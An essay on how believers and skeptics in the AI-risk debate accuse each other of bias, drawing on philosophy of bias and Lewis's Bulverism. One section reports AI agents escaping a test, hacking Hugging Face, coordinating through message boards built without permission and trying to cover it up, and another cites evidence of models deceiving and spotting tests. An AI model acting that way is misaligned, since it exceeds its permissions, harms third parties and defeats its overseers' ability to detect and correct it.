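# Accusations of Bias in the Debate over AI Risk

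## The dispute over AI risk and the meaning of bias

Researchers, company executives and writers disagree about whether artificial intelligence (AI) could cause human extinction or leave people permanently unable to control it. Believers think the chance of such an outcome is substantial, while skeptics think it is negligible or that nobody has given good reason to expect it. Both camps include eminent computer scientists, and people in each often attribute the other camp's opinion to a bias. Some skeptics say believers have fallen for hype or frightening stories, and some believers say skeptics are in denial or have money at stake. A claim that someone holds a view because of a bias is a bias attribution. To judge one, a reader needs to know what the camps disagree about and what a bias is.

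### What the two camps dispute

Most of the argument concerns how capable AI will become, how soon, and whether people can keep very capable systems under control. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines loss of control as scenarios in which advanced systems "come to operate outside of human control, with no clear path to regaining control". Researchers have tested for abilities that might lead to such scenarios, such as copying oneself to other machines or resisting shutdown. The results are evidence about those separate abilities, but do not establish that current systems could cause a full loss of control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes growing experimental evidence of deception, including models that can tell a test from real use, but finds too little evidence to determine reliably whether today's abilities and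 tendencies would lead to a loss of control.

Believers in AI risk differ a good deal over how likely catastrophe is. Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, puts the chance near 100 percent. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate for his early work on neural networks, has at various times given 10, 20 and 50 percent. Morris (2026) reports both men's estimates in *VET*, a framework for sorting American media talk about AI into four narratives that she calls Hype, Doom, Denial and Normalcy. In 2023 many scientists and executives signed a one-sentence statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed it, and Morris also cites essays by both men as examples of Hype, the narrative in which powerful AI soon brings abundance. The two views are compatible, since both rest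 on the forecast that AI will soon be very capable. Not every signer was necessarily a believer, because some, Morris notes, may have meant only that the risk was above zero, perhaps over a very long time.

Some skeptics doubt that AI will gain the abilities it would need to be so dangerous. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the linguist Emily Bender calls "artificial intelligence" a marketing term that was coined for a grant proposal in the 1950s and has never referred to a coherent set of technologies. *The AI Con* (2025), which she wrote with the sociologist Alex Hanna, describes language models as producing fluent text without understanding it. Bender and Hanna still expect AI to do damage, because institutions will adopt systems that work badly. The psychologist Gary Marcus has a narrower doubt. He thinks that the methods behind today's models will fail and that systems with explicit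 knowledge and logic would do better. Someone could share his doubt and still believe that AI built another way could cause extinction.

Other skeptics expect AI to become powerful but stay manageable. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor described AI as a tool that people can and should stay in control of, without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. They expected its effects to take decades, as electricity's did. They also called superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, "incoherent as usually conceptualized", which placed them partly among those who doubt how capable AI will become. By November 2026 the emphasis had shifted. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI transformative and base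 their case on how fast people and organizations can change.

Critics bring different charges against these two kinds of skeptic. Morris faults those who doubt AI's abilities for ignoring what it already does, such as solving longstanding mathematical problems and finding software flaws that human experts had missed. She objects that the Normalcy narrative is based on the slow spread of earlier inventions, while AI is advancing much faster, and adds that people are bad at understanding exponential growth. Some charges make sense against only one kind of skeptic. A company that sells AI has a financial reason to believe that its product is both powerful and safe, but not that it doesn't work, so "follow the money" is a poor explanation of Bender's view.

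*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025, revised September 2026) gives the most detailed account of where the arguments diverge. The researchers used several language models to extract the arguments about AI from 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, then paired each optimistic argument about extinction with each pessimistic one from a different speaker. Of 9,182 pairs, 82 percent contradicted each other. For each contradiction, the researchers used the models to search for the root premises, which, if settled, would resolve the other disagreements.

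| Type of premise | Share of all premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Present facts | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Cause and effect | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Values | 16.6% | 11.1% |

One of Koçak and colleagues' pairs is Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who puts the risk at effectively zero, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who puts it at 99 percent. The two agree on the present state of the technology, and both regard extinction as unacceptable. LeCun expects abilities to arrive gradually, with defensive AI assistants filtering out hostile AI much as a spam filter blocks junk mail. Yampolskiy compares permanent control to a perpetual motion machine. He argues that it would require the most complex software ever written to stay free of bugs for a century or more, and that a single failure might leave no chance to recover. One host chose the podcast's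 guests, and Koçak and colleagues make no claim about why anyone holds a view. Still, if the camps divide mainly over forecasts and mechanisms, bias could easily affect their views, because a person can misjudge the future for years before events reveal the mistake.

### What counts as a bias

In *Bias: A Philosophical Study* (2022), the philosopher Thomas Kelly says bias involves "a systematic departure from a norm or standard of correctness". A review in Public Discourse (2023) illustrates this with a criminal court, whose standard is to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent. Courts sometimes fail because of faulty evidence or simple misjudgment, and these failures involve no bias if they follow no pattern. But a judge who presumes that defendants of one race are probably guilty will make errors that follow a pattern. For forecasts about AI, the obvious standard is accuracy, so a biased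 forecaster is one who tends to overestimate the danger or tends to underestimate it. Who seems biased to an observer therefore depends partly on the observer's own view of the danger, a consequence Kelly accepts.

Kelly's definition of bias as a systematic departure from a standard of correctness seems too broad. It covers a pupil who makes the same slip in every long division, and someone who regularly argues that because rain makes streets wet and the street is wet, it must have rained. Both are making mistakes, but few people would call either of them biased. Johnson (2024), in *Varieties of Bias*, gives the example of a speaker who always pronounces "Gödel" as "girdle". Kelly answers that he is offering an explication, a sharpened version of an everyday concept that may depart from ordinary usage at the edges. This works well enough for pronunciation but is less convincing for logic,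 since reasoning is exactly what people have in mind when they accuse each other of bias. Kelly also responds to counterexamples by appealing to a neutral sense of the word, as in a biased coin. Berker (2025), in *Comments on Kelly*, doubts that the word has such a sense and argues that distinguishing the two senses does not save the definition.

In the dispute over AI risk, most of the trouble with defining bias as a departure from a standard goes away if the departure must also favor one answer to the question at issue. A mistake in long division does not favor either side, but if a forecaster's mistake made the danger come out smaller every time, it would be natural to call it bias.

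Johnson defends a rival account, in which a bias is whatever leads a mind or machine to one conclusion when the evidence fits several. Human vision, for example, assumes that light comes from above, and without some such assumption the brain could not tell a bump from a hollow. Biases in this sense are unavoidable and often useful. The account has some appeal here, because the evidence is too thin to show whether today's AI abilities would lead to a loss of control, so anyone with a firm opinion must be relying on something else as well. But it also makes both camps biased by necessity, which leaves the accusation almost meaningless. Kelly's *In Defense of Bias* (2025) replies that many standard cases of bias are not best understood as gaps in the evidence. His account suits the dispute over AI risk better, because people who accuse an opponent of bias mean that the opponent has gone wrong.

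An accuser also has to say which standard the opponent has violated. A forecaster might weigh her evidence fairly and extrapolate from decades of slow progress just before progress speeds up. Her predictions will then all miss in the same direction, which makes her biased by the standard of accuracy but not by the standard of how she used her evidence.

A biased method can also give a more accurate result than an unbiased one in a single case. Suppose that 52 percent of a country's voters favor a candidate. One pollster uses a biased method, interviewing a thousand people in a single small city, but the city happens to mirror the whole country and the poll reports 52 percent. This pollster's case comes from the Public Discourse review of Kelly's book. Another pollster uses an unbiased method, drawing a thousand names at random from the full electorate, and reports 49 percent. Chance alone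 causes an error of three points or more in about 6 percent of polls that size. The second pollster is still the better choice for the next election, because the first was right only by luck.

### Error, ignorance, dishonesty and conflict of interest

People often use "bias" to mean other things, the simplest of which is random error. A forecaster who predicts five AI milestones a year too early and five a year too late is inaccurate but not biased. Averaging many forecasts reduces random error but doesn't remove a bias they all share.

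Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with training or work experience in AI, and 63 percent had either never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. This is the idea that, whatever their final goals, advanced AI systems will tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. Respondents who worried least about catastrophe were also the least familiar with such concepts. If they are less worried because they lack information, reading should change their views, while a bias might survive any amount of reading. The survey results fit both explanations, because people who already find a subject unconvincing have less reason to study it. The most worried respondents, however, knew slightly less about practical machine learning.

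Bender and Hanna object to the term "artificial intelligence" as intentionally misleading to consumers. That is an accusation of dishonesty rather than bias, since biased people are usually sincere. Supporting it would require evidence of what the sellers privately believe. Evidence that they are overoptimistic would count against it, since people who believe their own exaggerations are not lying.

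A conflict of interest is a reason to look for bias, but showing that someone is biased takes further evidence. Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, points out that many AI researchers and executives owe their careers, funding and stock options to the unobstructed development of AI, and he compares them to tobacco companies that assured the public for years that cigarettes were safe. An engineer with stock options has this conflict even if her judgment of the risk is sound. A safety researcher paid by donors who worry about extinction also has a conflict, but with the opposite incentive.

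### Four families of alleged bias

The biases that the camps accuse each other of have different sources. Cognitive biases come from the way the mind makes estimates, regardless of what the person hopes for. People judge how likely something is partly by how easily examples come to mind, so a vivid story of machines taking over could make a catastrophe seem more probable than it is. Normalcy bias, the tendency to assume despite warnings that life will go on as usual, would make it seem less probable. Difficulty reasoning about exponential growth is also a cognitive bias.

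Motivational biases come from what a person wants to be true. Psychologists call it motivated reasoning when someone weighs evidence so as to reach the conclusion he wants. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the blogger oliviahelens supposes that Narayanan and Kapoor's essay stays popular mainly because people would like it to be true, and admits to the same wish. Yampolskiy quotes the researcher Seth Baum's suggestion that people have a motive to reject the prospect of machines outperforming humans because it threatens their sense of self-worth. People who believe in AI risk can have motives too, such as wanting their own field to be the most important one in the world.

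Social biases come from what a group rewards. If a laboratory mocks people who worry about AI risk, or a circle of friends treats doubt about extinction risk as a moral failing, members who want to be heard will learn which opinions to voice, and after a while may hear few others. Kelly argues in *Some Surprising Truths about Bias* that a person can count as biased because of their social environment even when their thinking is flawless.

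In the last family, the distortion comes from selection effects, which can tilt a group's opinion even if every member reasons well, because people with a different opinion never joined or never answered. Field emailed his survey to 1,090 people and about a tenth replied. Most of the safety researchers who replied came from a single fellowship program in Cambridge. AI companies may select in a similar way, since people who think the technology is worthless, or that building it is reckless, are less likely to apply for jobs there. The results of a staff survey would then depend heavily on who applies.

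## What each side says is wrong with the other's thinking

In autumn 2026, a resignation at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, set off a public quarrel in which believers and skeptics made most of their usual accusations against each other. Some were about bias and others about dishonesty, ignorance or harmful effects, but the accusers often did not distinguish between them.

### Coxon, Hubinger and the charge of marketing

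On September 8, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic and the AI industry. He worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns general abilities from huge amounts of data. He had spent about three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, and he accused both of "gambling with our lives". Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, points out that Coxon's complaint was that the companies' safety work could not withstand the pressure to compete, not that it was fake. Coxon said researchers who saw the danger kept going because they expected a rival to speed ahead if they stopped. Coxon also wrote that AI's developers "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone before the decade is out, and added, "This is not a marketing stunt."

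The next day Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), replied that Coxon was correct. He personally put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent. Stanciuc reports that Hubinger believed Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) reports that two more Anthropic researchers called Coxon's account "broadly accurate", and that on September 13 the chief executive, Dario Amodei, told CNN he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed.

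A warning from inside an AI company can lead people to suspect that somebody profits from it. Mills (2026) reports in *Scoop* that Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his equity there would have vested. He told Axios that he therefore had nothing to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". He still owned equity in OpenAI, but a thread accusing OpenAI of gambling with people's lives seems unlikely to raise the value of that equity.

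Some of Coxon's critics suspected a campaign because the Wall Street Journal had published an exclusive quoting him 18 minutes before his thread appeared, and three accounts that deal with AI policy shared the thread within 15 minutes. paddo takes this for an ordinary press embargo, which anyone leaving with a message would arrange. Other attacks were cruder. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, objects to false claims about how long Coxon had worked at Anthropic and to a thread that portrayed him as a Democratic operative without real evidence. Marcus disagrees with Coxon on the substance and calls the extinction scenarios "absurd end-of-the-world fantasies". But he thinks Coxon's three years at the two companies put him in a good position to report what people there believe. He considers the question of whether those beliefs are right to be partly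 outside Coxon's expertise.

Believers also looked for money behind the attacks. *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026) describes a wave of accounts on X accusing people who warn about AI of running a paid influence campaign. Johnston argues that industry insiders and political groups with their own motives for keeping AI unregulated were promoting many of these accusations. He concedes that many well-funded groups are trying to publicize warnings about AI, and that they deserve skepticism as well.

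### What skeptics say about believers

*AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) lists three versions of the charge that warnings work as marketing, to rebut them. Scott Alexander is a psychiatrist and blogger who puts the chance of human extinction from AI between one in five and one in three. In the first version, companies talk up the danger because a machine capable of wiping out humanity would also be capable of doing a customer's paperwork. In the second, they want to distract from harms that AI already does. The third, which he says is the most popular, is regulatory capture: if AI is too dangerous for most people to build, governments may reserve it for a few large companies with political connections.

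Alexander thinks all three are plainly false. He cites a 2024 survey by Grace and colleagues of 1,580 researchers, most of them academics, who had presented at large AI conferences. More than half put the chance of extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power at 10 percent or more. He also points to people who gave up money to warn others, such as Daniel Kokotajlo, who refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement when he left OpenAI in 2024, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in equity. Alexander also has a 62-page record of a debate about AI risk between Amodei, Eliezer Yudkowsky and others from October 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed and when Amodei did not work in technology.

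The 2013 document is the best of this evidence, since Amodei can hardly have invented the worry to sell a product he would not have for years. The survey is weaker support for Alexander's claim that outsiders are just as concerned as insiders, because the totals he gives don't compare the two groups. He also counts Geoffrey Hinton as unaffiliated with a major AI company, although Hinton worked at Google until he resigned in 2023. Even so, the evidence makes it hard to argue that the worry as a whole began as a sales pitch. A company could still let its own interests influence when and how loudly it voices a sincere worry.

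Some critics accept that people who warn about AI risk mean what they say. In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (2026), the science writer Philip Ball writes that Coxon left because he was truly worried and that Hubinger was "acting in good faith". Ball still thinks that alarm can work as salesmanship, since it makes the technology sound powerful. In a later essay, *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, he describes how a sales pitch might turn into a bias. He argues that the technology companies cultivated a myth of super-smart men whose inventions are beyond the rest of us, and did it so successfully that they now seem to believe it. On this account, they think AI is dangerous partly because it flatters them to have made something so dangerous. Unlike the charge of marketing, this accusation of status-seeking assumes that the speaker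 is sincere.

The complaint that talk of extinction distracts from AI's known harms doesn't depend on what anyone believes. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, finds it suspicious that Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk all called for a slowdown just as opposition to data centers and to AI in classrooms was growing. But she says that such talk is a convenient way to avoid the known harms, whatever the executives believe. Ball makes a similar point about fraud and deepfakes. Even if Lennard and Ball are right about where the public's attention goes, that wouldn't show that anyone has overestimated the chance of extinction. Korman (2026), in *AI Doom Is Not Cybersecurity*, argues that the companies are distracted too. He blames an OpenAI agent's breach of a Medicare portal on mundane failures, and says that the companies' fixation on a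 coming "machine god" makes such failures worse.

The most common social accusation is that belief in AI risk resembles apocalyptic religion. Lennard hears "theological overtones" in the idea that we are approaching a threshold with either destruction or salvation beyond it. Duncan (2026) develops the comparison in *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse* through a history of the rationalist community, a network of people interested in clear thinking that formed around Yudkowsky's writing. He argues that the community incubated "salvation stories" along with abusive experiments and a liking for autocracy, and his chapter titles include "The prophet" and "Yudkowsky's Apostles". He thinks this past matters because people from that community are now asking the public to trust them about AI.

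The comparison with religion could mean that the story of AI risk resembles religious stories, which is little evidence of how anyone came to believe it. It could also mean that people adopted the belief because their friends held it. In that case, a thousand believers from one community provide much less independent support than a thousand believers who didn't know each other. This charge of group loyalty is the more serious one, and Alexander's evidence against the marketing theory doesn't rebut it. If anything, the 2013 debate supports the critics on this point, because it shows that Amodei was discussing extinction with Yudkowsky, the central figure of the community Duncan describes, years before OpenAI or Anthropic existed.

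Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023) quotes the psychologist's complaint that people worried about AI share "a bad epistemic habit (not to mention membership)" with parts of the rationalist community and of effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the ways of doing the most good. He describes the habit as starting from a couple of assumptions and building a long chain of abstract reasoning on them, adding one dubious premise after another.

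The charge matters because modest overestimates compound along such a chain. Suppose a catastrophe requires five steps, and a forecaster gives each an 80 percent chance if the earlier ones have happened. The chance of all five is 0.8 to the fifth power, or about 33 percent. If the right figure for each step was 70 percent, the chance would be only about 17 percent, roughly half the forecast. Believers can reply that a catastrophe might come about in more than one way, so a calculation that follows a single route may come out too low.

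Other critics point to fear. Kate Devlin, a professor of AI and society whom Ball quotes, says that the tweets by Coxon and Hubinger tap into "our very primal fears". A post on the rationalist forum LessWrong, *Consider chilling out in 2028*, raises the possibility from inside the community that some people were already anxious and then became anxious about AI. This is a claim about how mood affects an estimate. It is closer to a cognitive bias than to motivated reasoning, because an anxious person need not want a catastrophe.

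Attention can also distort the debate by making some views more visible than others. Ball observes that predictions of doom or utopia will always get more clicks than a description of AI as a useful tool and a "slop factory". If so, the public will hear too much from both extremes, even if all researchers are honest and their views are generally moderate.

### What believers say about skeptics

The accusations against skeptics mostly explain why somebody would underestimate a danger. The simplest is normalcy bias, as in Morris's complaint that people expect AI to spread as slowly as earlier inventions did. Someone with this bias may have no stake in the outcome. They have seen many warnings come to nothing and assume the next one will too.

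Denial is a different accusation from normalcy bias, although people often use the two terms together. Futrelle (2026) uses the label in the headline *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*. Calling people deniers usually implies that they have the evidence in front of them and refuse to accept it, perhaps because the thought is too frightening. The blogger oliviahelens suspected something like this when she attributed the popularity of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay to people wanting it to be true. Both normalcy bias and denial lower a person's estimate of the risk, but a vivid demonstration of danger ought to shake someone out of the habit of expecting normal life, while it might only give someone in denial more to avoid.

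Some people may be afraid of looking foolish. In one of his posts on September 8, which paddo quotes, Coxon wrote that executives "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" but "express fear privately". Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, described the public agreement that followed as a preference cascade, in which people who have been hiding an opinion start to admit it once they see others do so. If he is right, the companies' statements had for years made their staff sound calmer than they were. But Coxon's remark is about what people say in public, and it doesn't show that anyone who sincerely doubts the danger does so out of embarrassment.

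Professional pride supposedly biases people who would have to retract a public position. Alexander suggests this about Pinker when he calls him "stubborn" for continuing to say that AI would not improve much even after it had improved. Other believers think Pinker doesn't know the arguments. In the comments on *scott aaronson and steven pinker debate ai scaling*, a thread on the Alignment Forum, an admirer of his books was saddened that he had spent years in the debate without showing familiarity with instrumental convergence or corrigibility, an AI system's readiness to let people correct it. Another commenter thought it possible that he had not read about instrumental convergence or the orthogonality thesis, the idea that a system of any level of intelligence could have almost any goal. Pinker could refute this charge of ignorance by restating the arguments correctly.

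The last common accusation is about money. Yampolskiy makes it when he compares AI researchers to tobacco companies, and Alexander implies it in a parenthetical remark. He notes that two of the three scientists often called the godfathers of AI now warn about it, while the third, Yann LeCun, "runs a $3 billion AI company, and says he isn't worried". Lennard similarly uses the wealth of Altman, Amodei and Musk to cast doubt on their warnings. Owning an AI company is thus used to explain both alarm and calm, so this explanation needs further evidence before it counts against either opinion.

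### Two readings of the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, had escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. On September 14 Futrelle and Ball published articles that drew opposite conclusions from the incident.

Futrelle, writing in The Nation, compares the incident to seeing a cockroach in an apartment, which usually means there are many more. Anthropic and Meta soon disclosed that their agents had broken into other companies as well. Independent researchers later found that about 1,200 agents had taken part in the attack on Hugging Face. The agents had used secret message boards, which they built without permission, to plan the attack and then to try to cover it up. Futrelle quotes one of the researchers, Ajeya Cotra, who wrote that the incident "feels like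 it's more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She worried that future swarms would be better at hiding their tracks.

Ball, in The New World, takes his account of the incident from the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell. She points out that OpenAI had turned off the safeguards that normally prevent hacking and that its engineers had accidentally left the model a route to the internet. The operators could have switched it off at any time if they had been paying attention. Ball therefore argues that reporters shifted responsibility away from the company when they wrote that the AI had "gone rogue". He also criticizes the investigators' report for describing the agents as "coordinators" and "recruiters", as if they were an organization's staff, while leaving out the corporation itself.

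The two articles are compatible as accounts of what happened. Ball could accept that 1,200 agents worked together, and Futrelle could accept that OpenAI's security was poor. They disagree about what the incident is evidence for. Mitchell's point about the safeguards weakens the comparison with cockroaches, since agents that attack other companies only when somebody has disabled their safeguards would be a narrower problem than an infestation. But an off switch is useful only if operators notice that something is wrong, and the attempted cover-up suggests that noticing may get harder. Both conclusions could be checked by testing agents with the safeguards left on and measuring how reliably operators catch agents that try to hide. The headline labels, "deniers" and "apocalyptic fantasies", add nothing to either argument.

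### The exchange between Pinker and Alexander

The longest argument of the season was between Pinker and Alexander, who by Pinker's account agree on almost everything else. It began on September 20, when Alexander wrote on X that Pinker had done enough "calling us paranoid and preposterous" and challenged him to a public debate. In a second post, Alexander said that Pinker's main contributions to the discussion were claims he had made or helped to spread that believers fear AI only because they are male, that nobody should trust people with "unconventional lifestyles", and that the whole group deserved to be laughed out of the room. Whether or not the list is fair, it contains only complaints about how Pinker treats believers and no argument about AI.

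Pinker (2026), in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, declined the debate on September 26, saying that such events reward zingers and are a poor way to find the truth. He apologized for any inadvertent offense, praised Alexander's integrity and denied ever calling him names. He stood by the word "preposterous" for most of the scenarios, beginning with the one in which an AI that makes paperclips uses human bodies as raw material. He wrote that Alexander was taking criticism of a claim personally, and that "attacking an idea should not be confused with attacking a person".

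That distinction holds well enough for "preposterous," which described scenarios, but less well for what Pinker wrote in 2023. A "bad epistemic habit" is a fault in people, and the remark about shared membership invites readers to distrust them because of who they associate with. Pinker named nobody in that passage, so he could truthfully say he had never insulted Alexander. But a member of the group could reasonably take the remark personally.

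In the letter, Pinker also argues that doom scenarios treat intelligence as a single quantity of power that can be extrapolated from animals to people and then to an all-knowing machine. In his view, any intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and it can learn about the world only through observation and experiment. If he is right, a machine could surpass people at many tasks and still lack the general superiority that a takeover would require.

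Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, answered this on October 6 with the simpler claim that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, that later models will be more intelligent still, and that nobody has given a good reason why progress should stop just short of the human level. He adds that psychologists have found a general factor, a tendency for different mental abilities to rise and fall together, in rats and nonhuman primates as well as people. Something similar holds between generations of AI, where the models that translate best also tend to write the best sonnets and make the best political forecasts. This is good evidence that the abilities have improved together so far. It is weaker against Pinker's point about experiments, because a machine that is better at everything might still have to wait for the results of a slow clinical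 trial.

By Alexander's account, Pinker began predicting in 2019 that AI would not get much more intelligent than it already was. In a 2022 debate, Pinker guessed that larger models would still make mistakes such as failing to add one trophy to two. GPT-4 managed it easily. In 2023 Pinker said he doubted that AI would "improve exponentially". These failed predictions count against the theory of intelligence behind them, so they are relevant to the argument about AI. Alexander also says Pinker is "just being stubborn" to explain why he kept the theory, but Alexander's case would be as strong without that explanation.

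The rest of what Alexander writes about Pinker is a deliberate attack. He calls Pinker's public writing on AI "dishonorable" and says he would enjoy reading it back to him on a stage, asking "Really? *Really?*" after each sentence and watching him squirm. He promises to deal with the arguments first and impugn Pinker's honor afterwards, which at least lets a reader tell the attack from the reasoning. Pinker says he made no personal attacks, but Alexander says Pinker made many and that his own are a response.

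Pinker replied at length on November 23 in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026), which takes Alexander's taunt as its first heading and opens with a passage from *AI 2027*, a scenario that Alexander coauthored. In the scenario, an AI releases biological weapons in mid-2030 and kills almost everyone. Pinker notes that its authors had named 2027, by then about six weeks away, as the single most likely year, though he acknowledges that their median dates were later. He also observes that, by Alexander's odds, human extinction is more likely than Marco Rubio winning the 2028 Republican nomination. Pinker's tone is mocking, but he is criticizing a published forecast with dates and numbers, and events can show whether it was wrong.

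*Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026) quotes Pinker as calling Alexander's percentages "moods with decimal points". Ball had made a similar criticism of Hubinger's estimate, which seemed to him "plucked out of thin air". If they are right, the numbers are less precise than they look, but not necessarily too high, because a cheerful forecaster's estimates can also reflect mood. To make this a charge of bias, Pinker would have to add that the moods are usually fearful.

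Robbins, who writes as the novelist Ayn Rand might have, tells the two men that they agree on more than they admit. Both think AI is dangerous, both want to regulate it, and neither wants a ban. She says their only real disagreement is about what kind of thing the machine is. This fits what Koçak and colleagues found in podcast interviews, where the argument stemmed more often from disagreements about cause and effect than from disagreements about values or present facts.

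### Accusations that cross the camps

Some of the sharpest accusations come from people who share their target's opinion of the danger. Coxon, who left Anthropic, believes AI is dangerous, and so do many of his former colleagues. He thinks the company understands the stakes and races anyway, because its staff "believe no one else will act responsibly". He told Mills that there was perhaps "excessive paranoia" at the company about OpenAI and China, which can help to justify pushing ahead. He is describing motivated reasoning, in which people who want to keep building find a reason why they must. This could lead them to overestimate the danger from rivals and underestimate the danger from their own work.

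The Center for AI Safety, which organized the one-sentence statement on extinction in 2023, released a harsher statement in November 2026, which The Next Web reported that month in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*. The new statement calls Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and objects that it warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organizers also cite the company's decision in February 2026 to drop its unilateral commitments to pause. Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark, who has campaigned for years to reduce the risk of extinction, both signed. People who disagree so much about the danger could sign the same statement because it is about the company's conduct, which a believer may consider reckless and a skeptic may take as proof that the warnings are for show.

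Neither set of accusations fits Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan well. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* they look for a position between expecting superintelligence to remake society and defending the status quo. They expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the prospect of AI automating AI research, so it would be strange to accuse them of denial about the technology. But they doubt that this must end in superintelligence, and they see a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. Critics said the earlier essay showed normalcy bias, but that charge fits the new one poorly because it calls for institutional reform, which people who assume that life will go on as usual don't usually do.

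The table lists the main accusations with the error that each would produce if it were true.

| Accusation | Target | Family | Direction of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warnings are marketing or a bid for favorable regulation | AI companies | Motivational if sincere; otherwise dishonesty | Danger overstated |
| Warnings distract from present harms | AI executives | None; concerns effects | None implied |
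| Belief in AI's danger flatters its makers | Believers in the industry | Motivational | Danger overestimated |
| Belief in AI risk is a new apocalyptic religion | Believers, especially rationalists | Social | Danger overestimated |
| Believers follow their group | Believers, especially rationalists | Social | Danger overestimated |
| Anxiety has found an object | Believers | Cognitive | Danger overestimated |
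| Long chains of speculation | Believers | Cognitive | Danger overestimated |
| Extreme claims get the attention | The press and its audience | Selection effect | Danger and benefits both overestimated |
| Normalcy bias | Skeptics | Cognitive | Danger underestimated |
| Denial of a frightening thought | Skeptics | Motivational | Danger underestimated |
| Fear of looking foolish | Skeptics and quiet believers | Social | Danger understated |
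| Professional pride | Skeptics with a public record | Motivational | Danger underestimated |
| Money made from building AI | Skeptics in the industry | Motivational | Danger underestimated |
| "Nobody else will act responsibly" | Believers who build AI | Motivational | Danger from rivals overestimated, from own work underestimated |

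## Why explaining a belief does not refute it

Suppose one of these accusations is true, and a researcher believes in AI risk because her salary depends on alarm about AI. Her motive has no effect on what AI will do, so discovering it doesn't make the danger any larger or smaller. Yet people who explain an opponent's belief often write as if they had refuted it.

### The story of Ezekiel Bulver

C. S. Lewis, the novelist and literary scholar, called this mistake Bulverism. He published a short essay about it in the magazine Time and Tide in March 1941 and read a longer version to Oxford's Socratic Club in February 1944, according to A Pilgrim in Narnia's *The Words C.S. Lewis Made Up*. In the longer version, reprinted in Lewis's *God in the Dock*, he imagines the inventor of Bulverism, Ezekiel Bulver. At the age of five, Bulver heard his father maintain that two sides of a triangle are together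 longer than the third. His mother answered, "Oh you say that because you are a man." The boy concluded that "refutation is no necessary part of argument", since it is enough to assume that an opponent is wrong and then explain his error. But the father was right about triangles, whatever his motive for saying so.

Lewis was writing against Freudians and Marxists, who said that hidden complexes or class interests tainted other people's thinking. He asked them whether all thoughts are tainted or only some, and whether the taint makes a thought untrue. If all thoughts are tainted and the taint makes them untrue, Freudianism and Marxism are untrue too. If the taint doesn't make a thought untrue, it is no objection to their opponents' beliefs. The accuser therefore has to say that only some thoughts are tainted, and needs a way to tell which. The same applies to anyone who says that fear or vanity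 drives all opinion about AI, because that would include their own.

Lewis argues that looking for wishes won't identify the tainted thoughts, because some of the things people wish for are true. He imagines doing his accounts and concluding that he has a large balance at the bank. Someone who suspects wishful thinking can find out only by working through the sum. Lewis's psychology is relevant only if the arithmetic is wrong, in which case it may help explain how he made the mistake.

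Lewis also distinguishes the causes of a belief from the reasons for it. Reasons are axioms and inferences, while causes are mindless events that can produce things other than beliefs. A Bulverist, he says, tries to show that his opponents have only causes for their beliefs and that his own side has only reasons, but most people have both. An engineer might doubt AI risk partly because she would be embarrassed to change her mind and partly because she has a good argument about how slowly factories adopt new machines. Showing that she would be embarrassed does not refute her argument.

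Lewis goes further and calls a belief worthless if causes fully explain it. That seems too strong. A smoke alarm has no reasons for going off, but its noise is good evidence of fire because smoke triggers it. An expert's hunch about a danger can be informative in the same way if the danger helped cause the hunch.

### Related mistakes

Bulverism overlaps with other mistakes, including the genetic fallacy and the circumstantial ad hominem. The genetic fallacy is judging a claim true or false only by where the belief in it came from. It is broader than Bulverism because it also covers accepting a claim only because, for example, a wise grandmother said it. In a circumstantial ad hominem, someone attributes an opponent's position to self-interest or dogmatic bias. The philosopher David Hitchcock notes in *Why there is no argumentum ad hominem fallacy* that "ad hominem" originally meant arguing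 from premises that an opponent had already conceded. Textbooks began to use it for personal attacks only in the late 19th and early 20th centuries.

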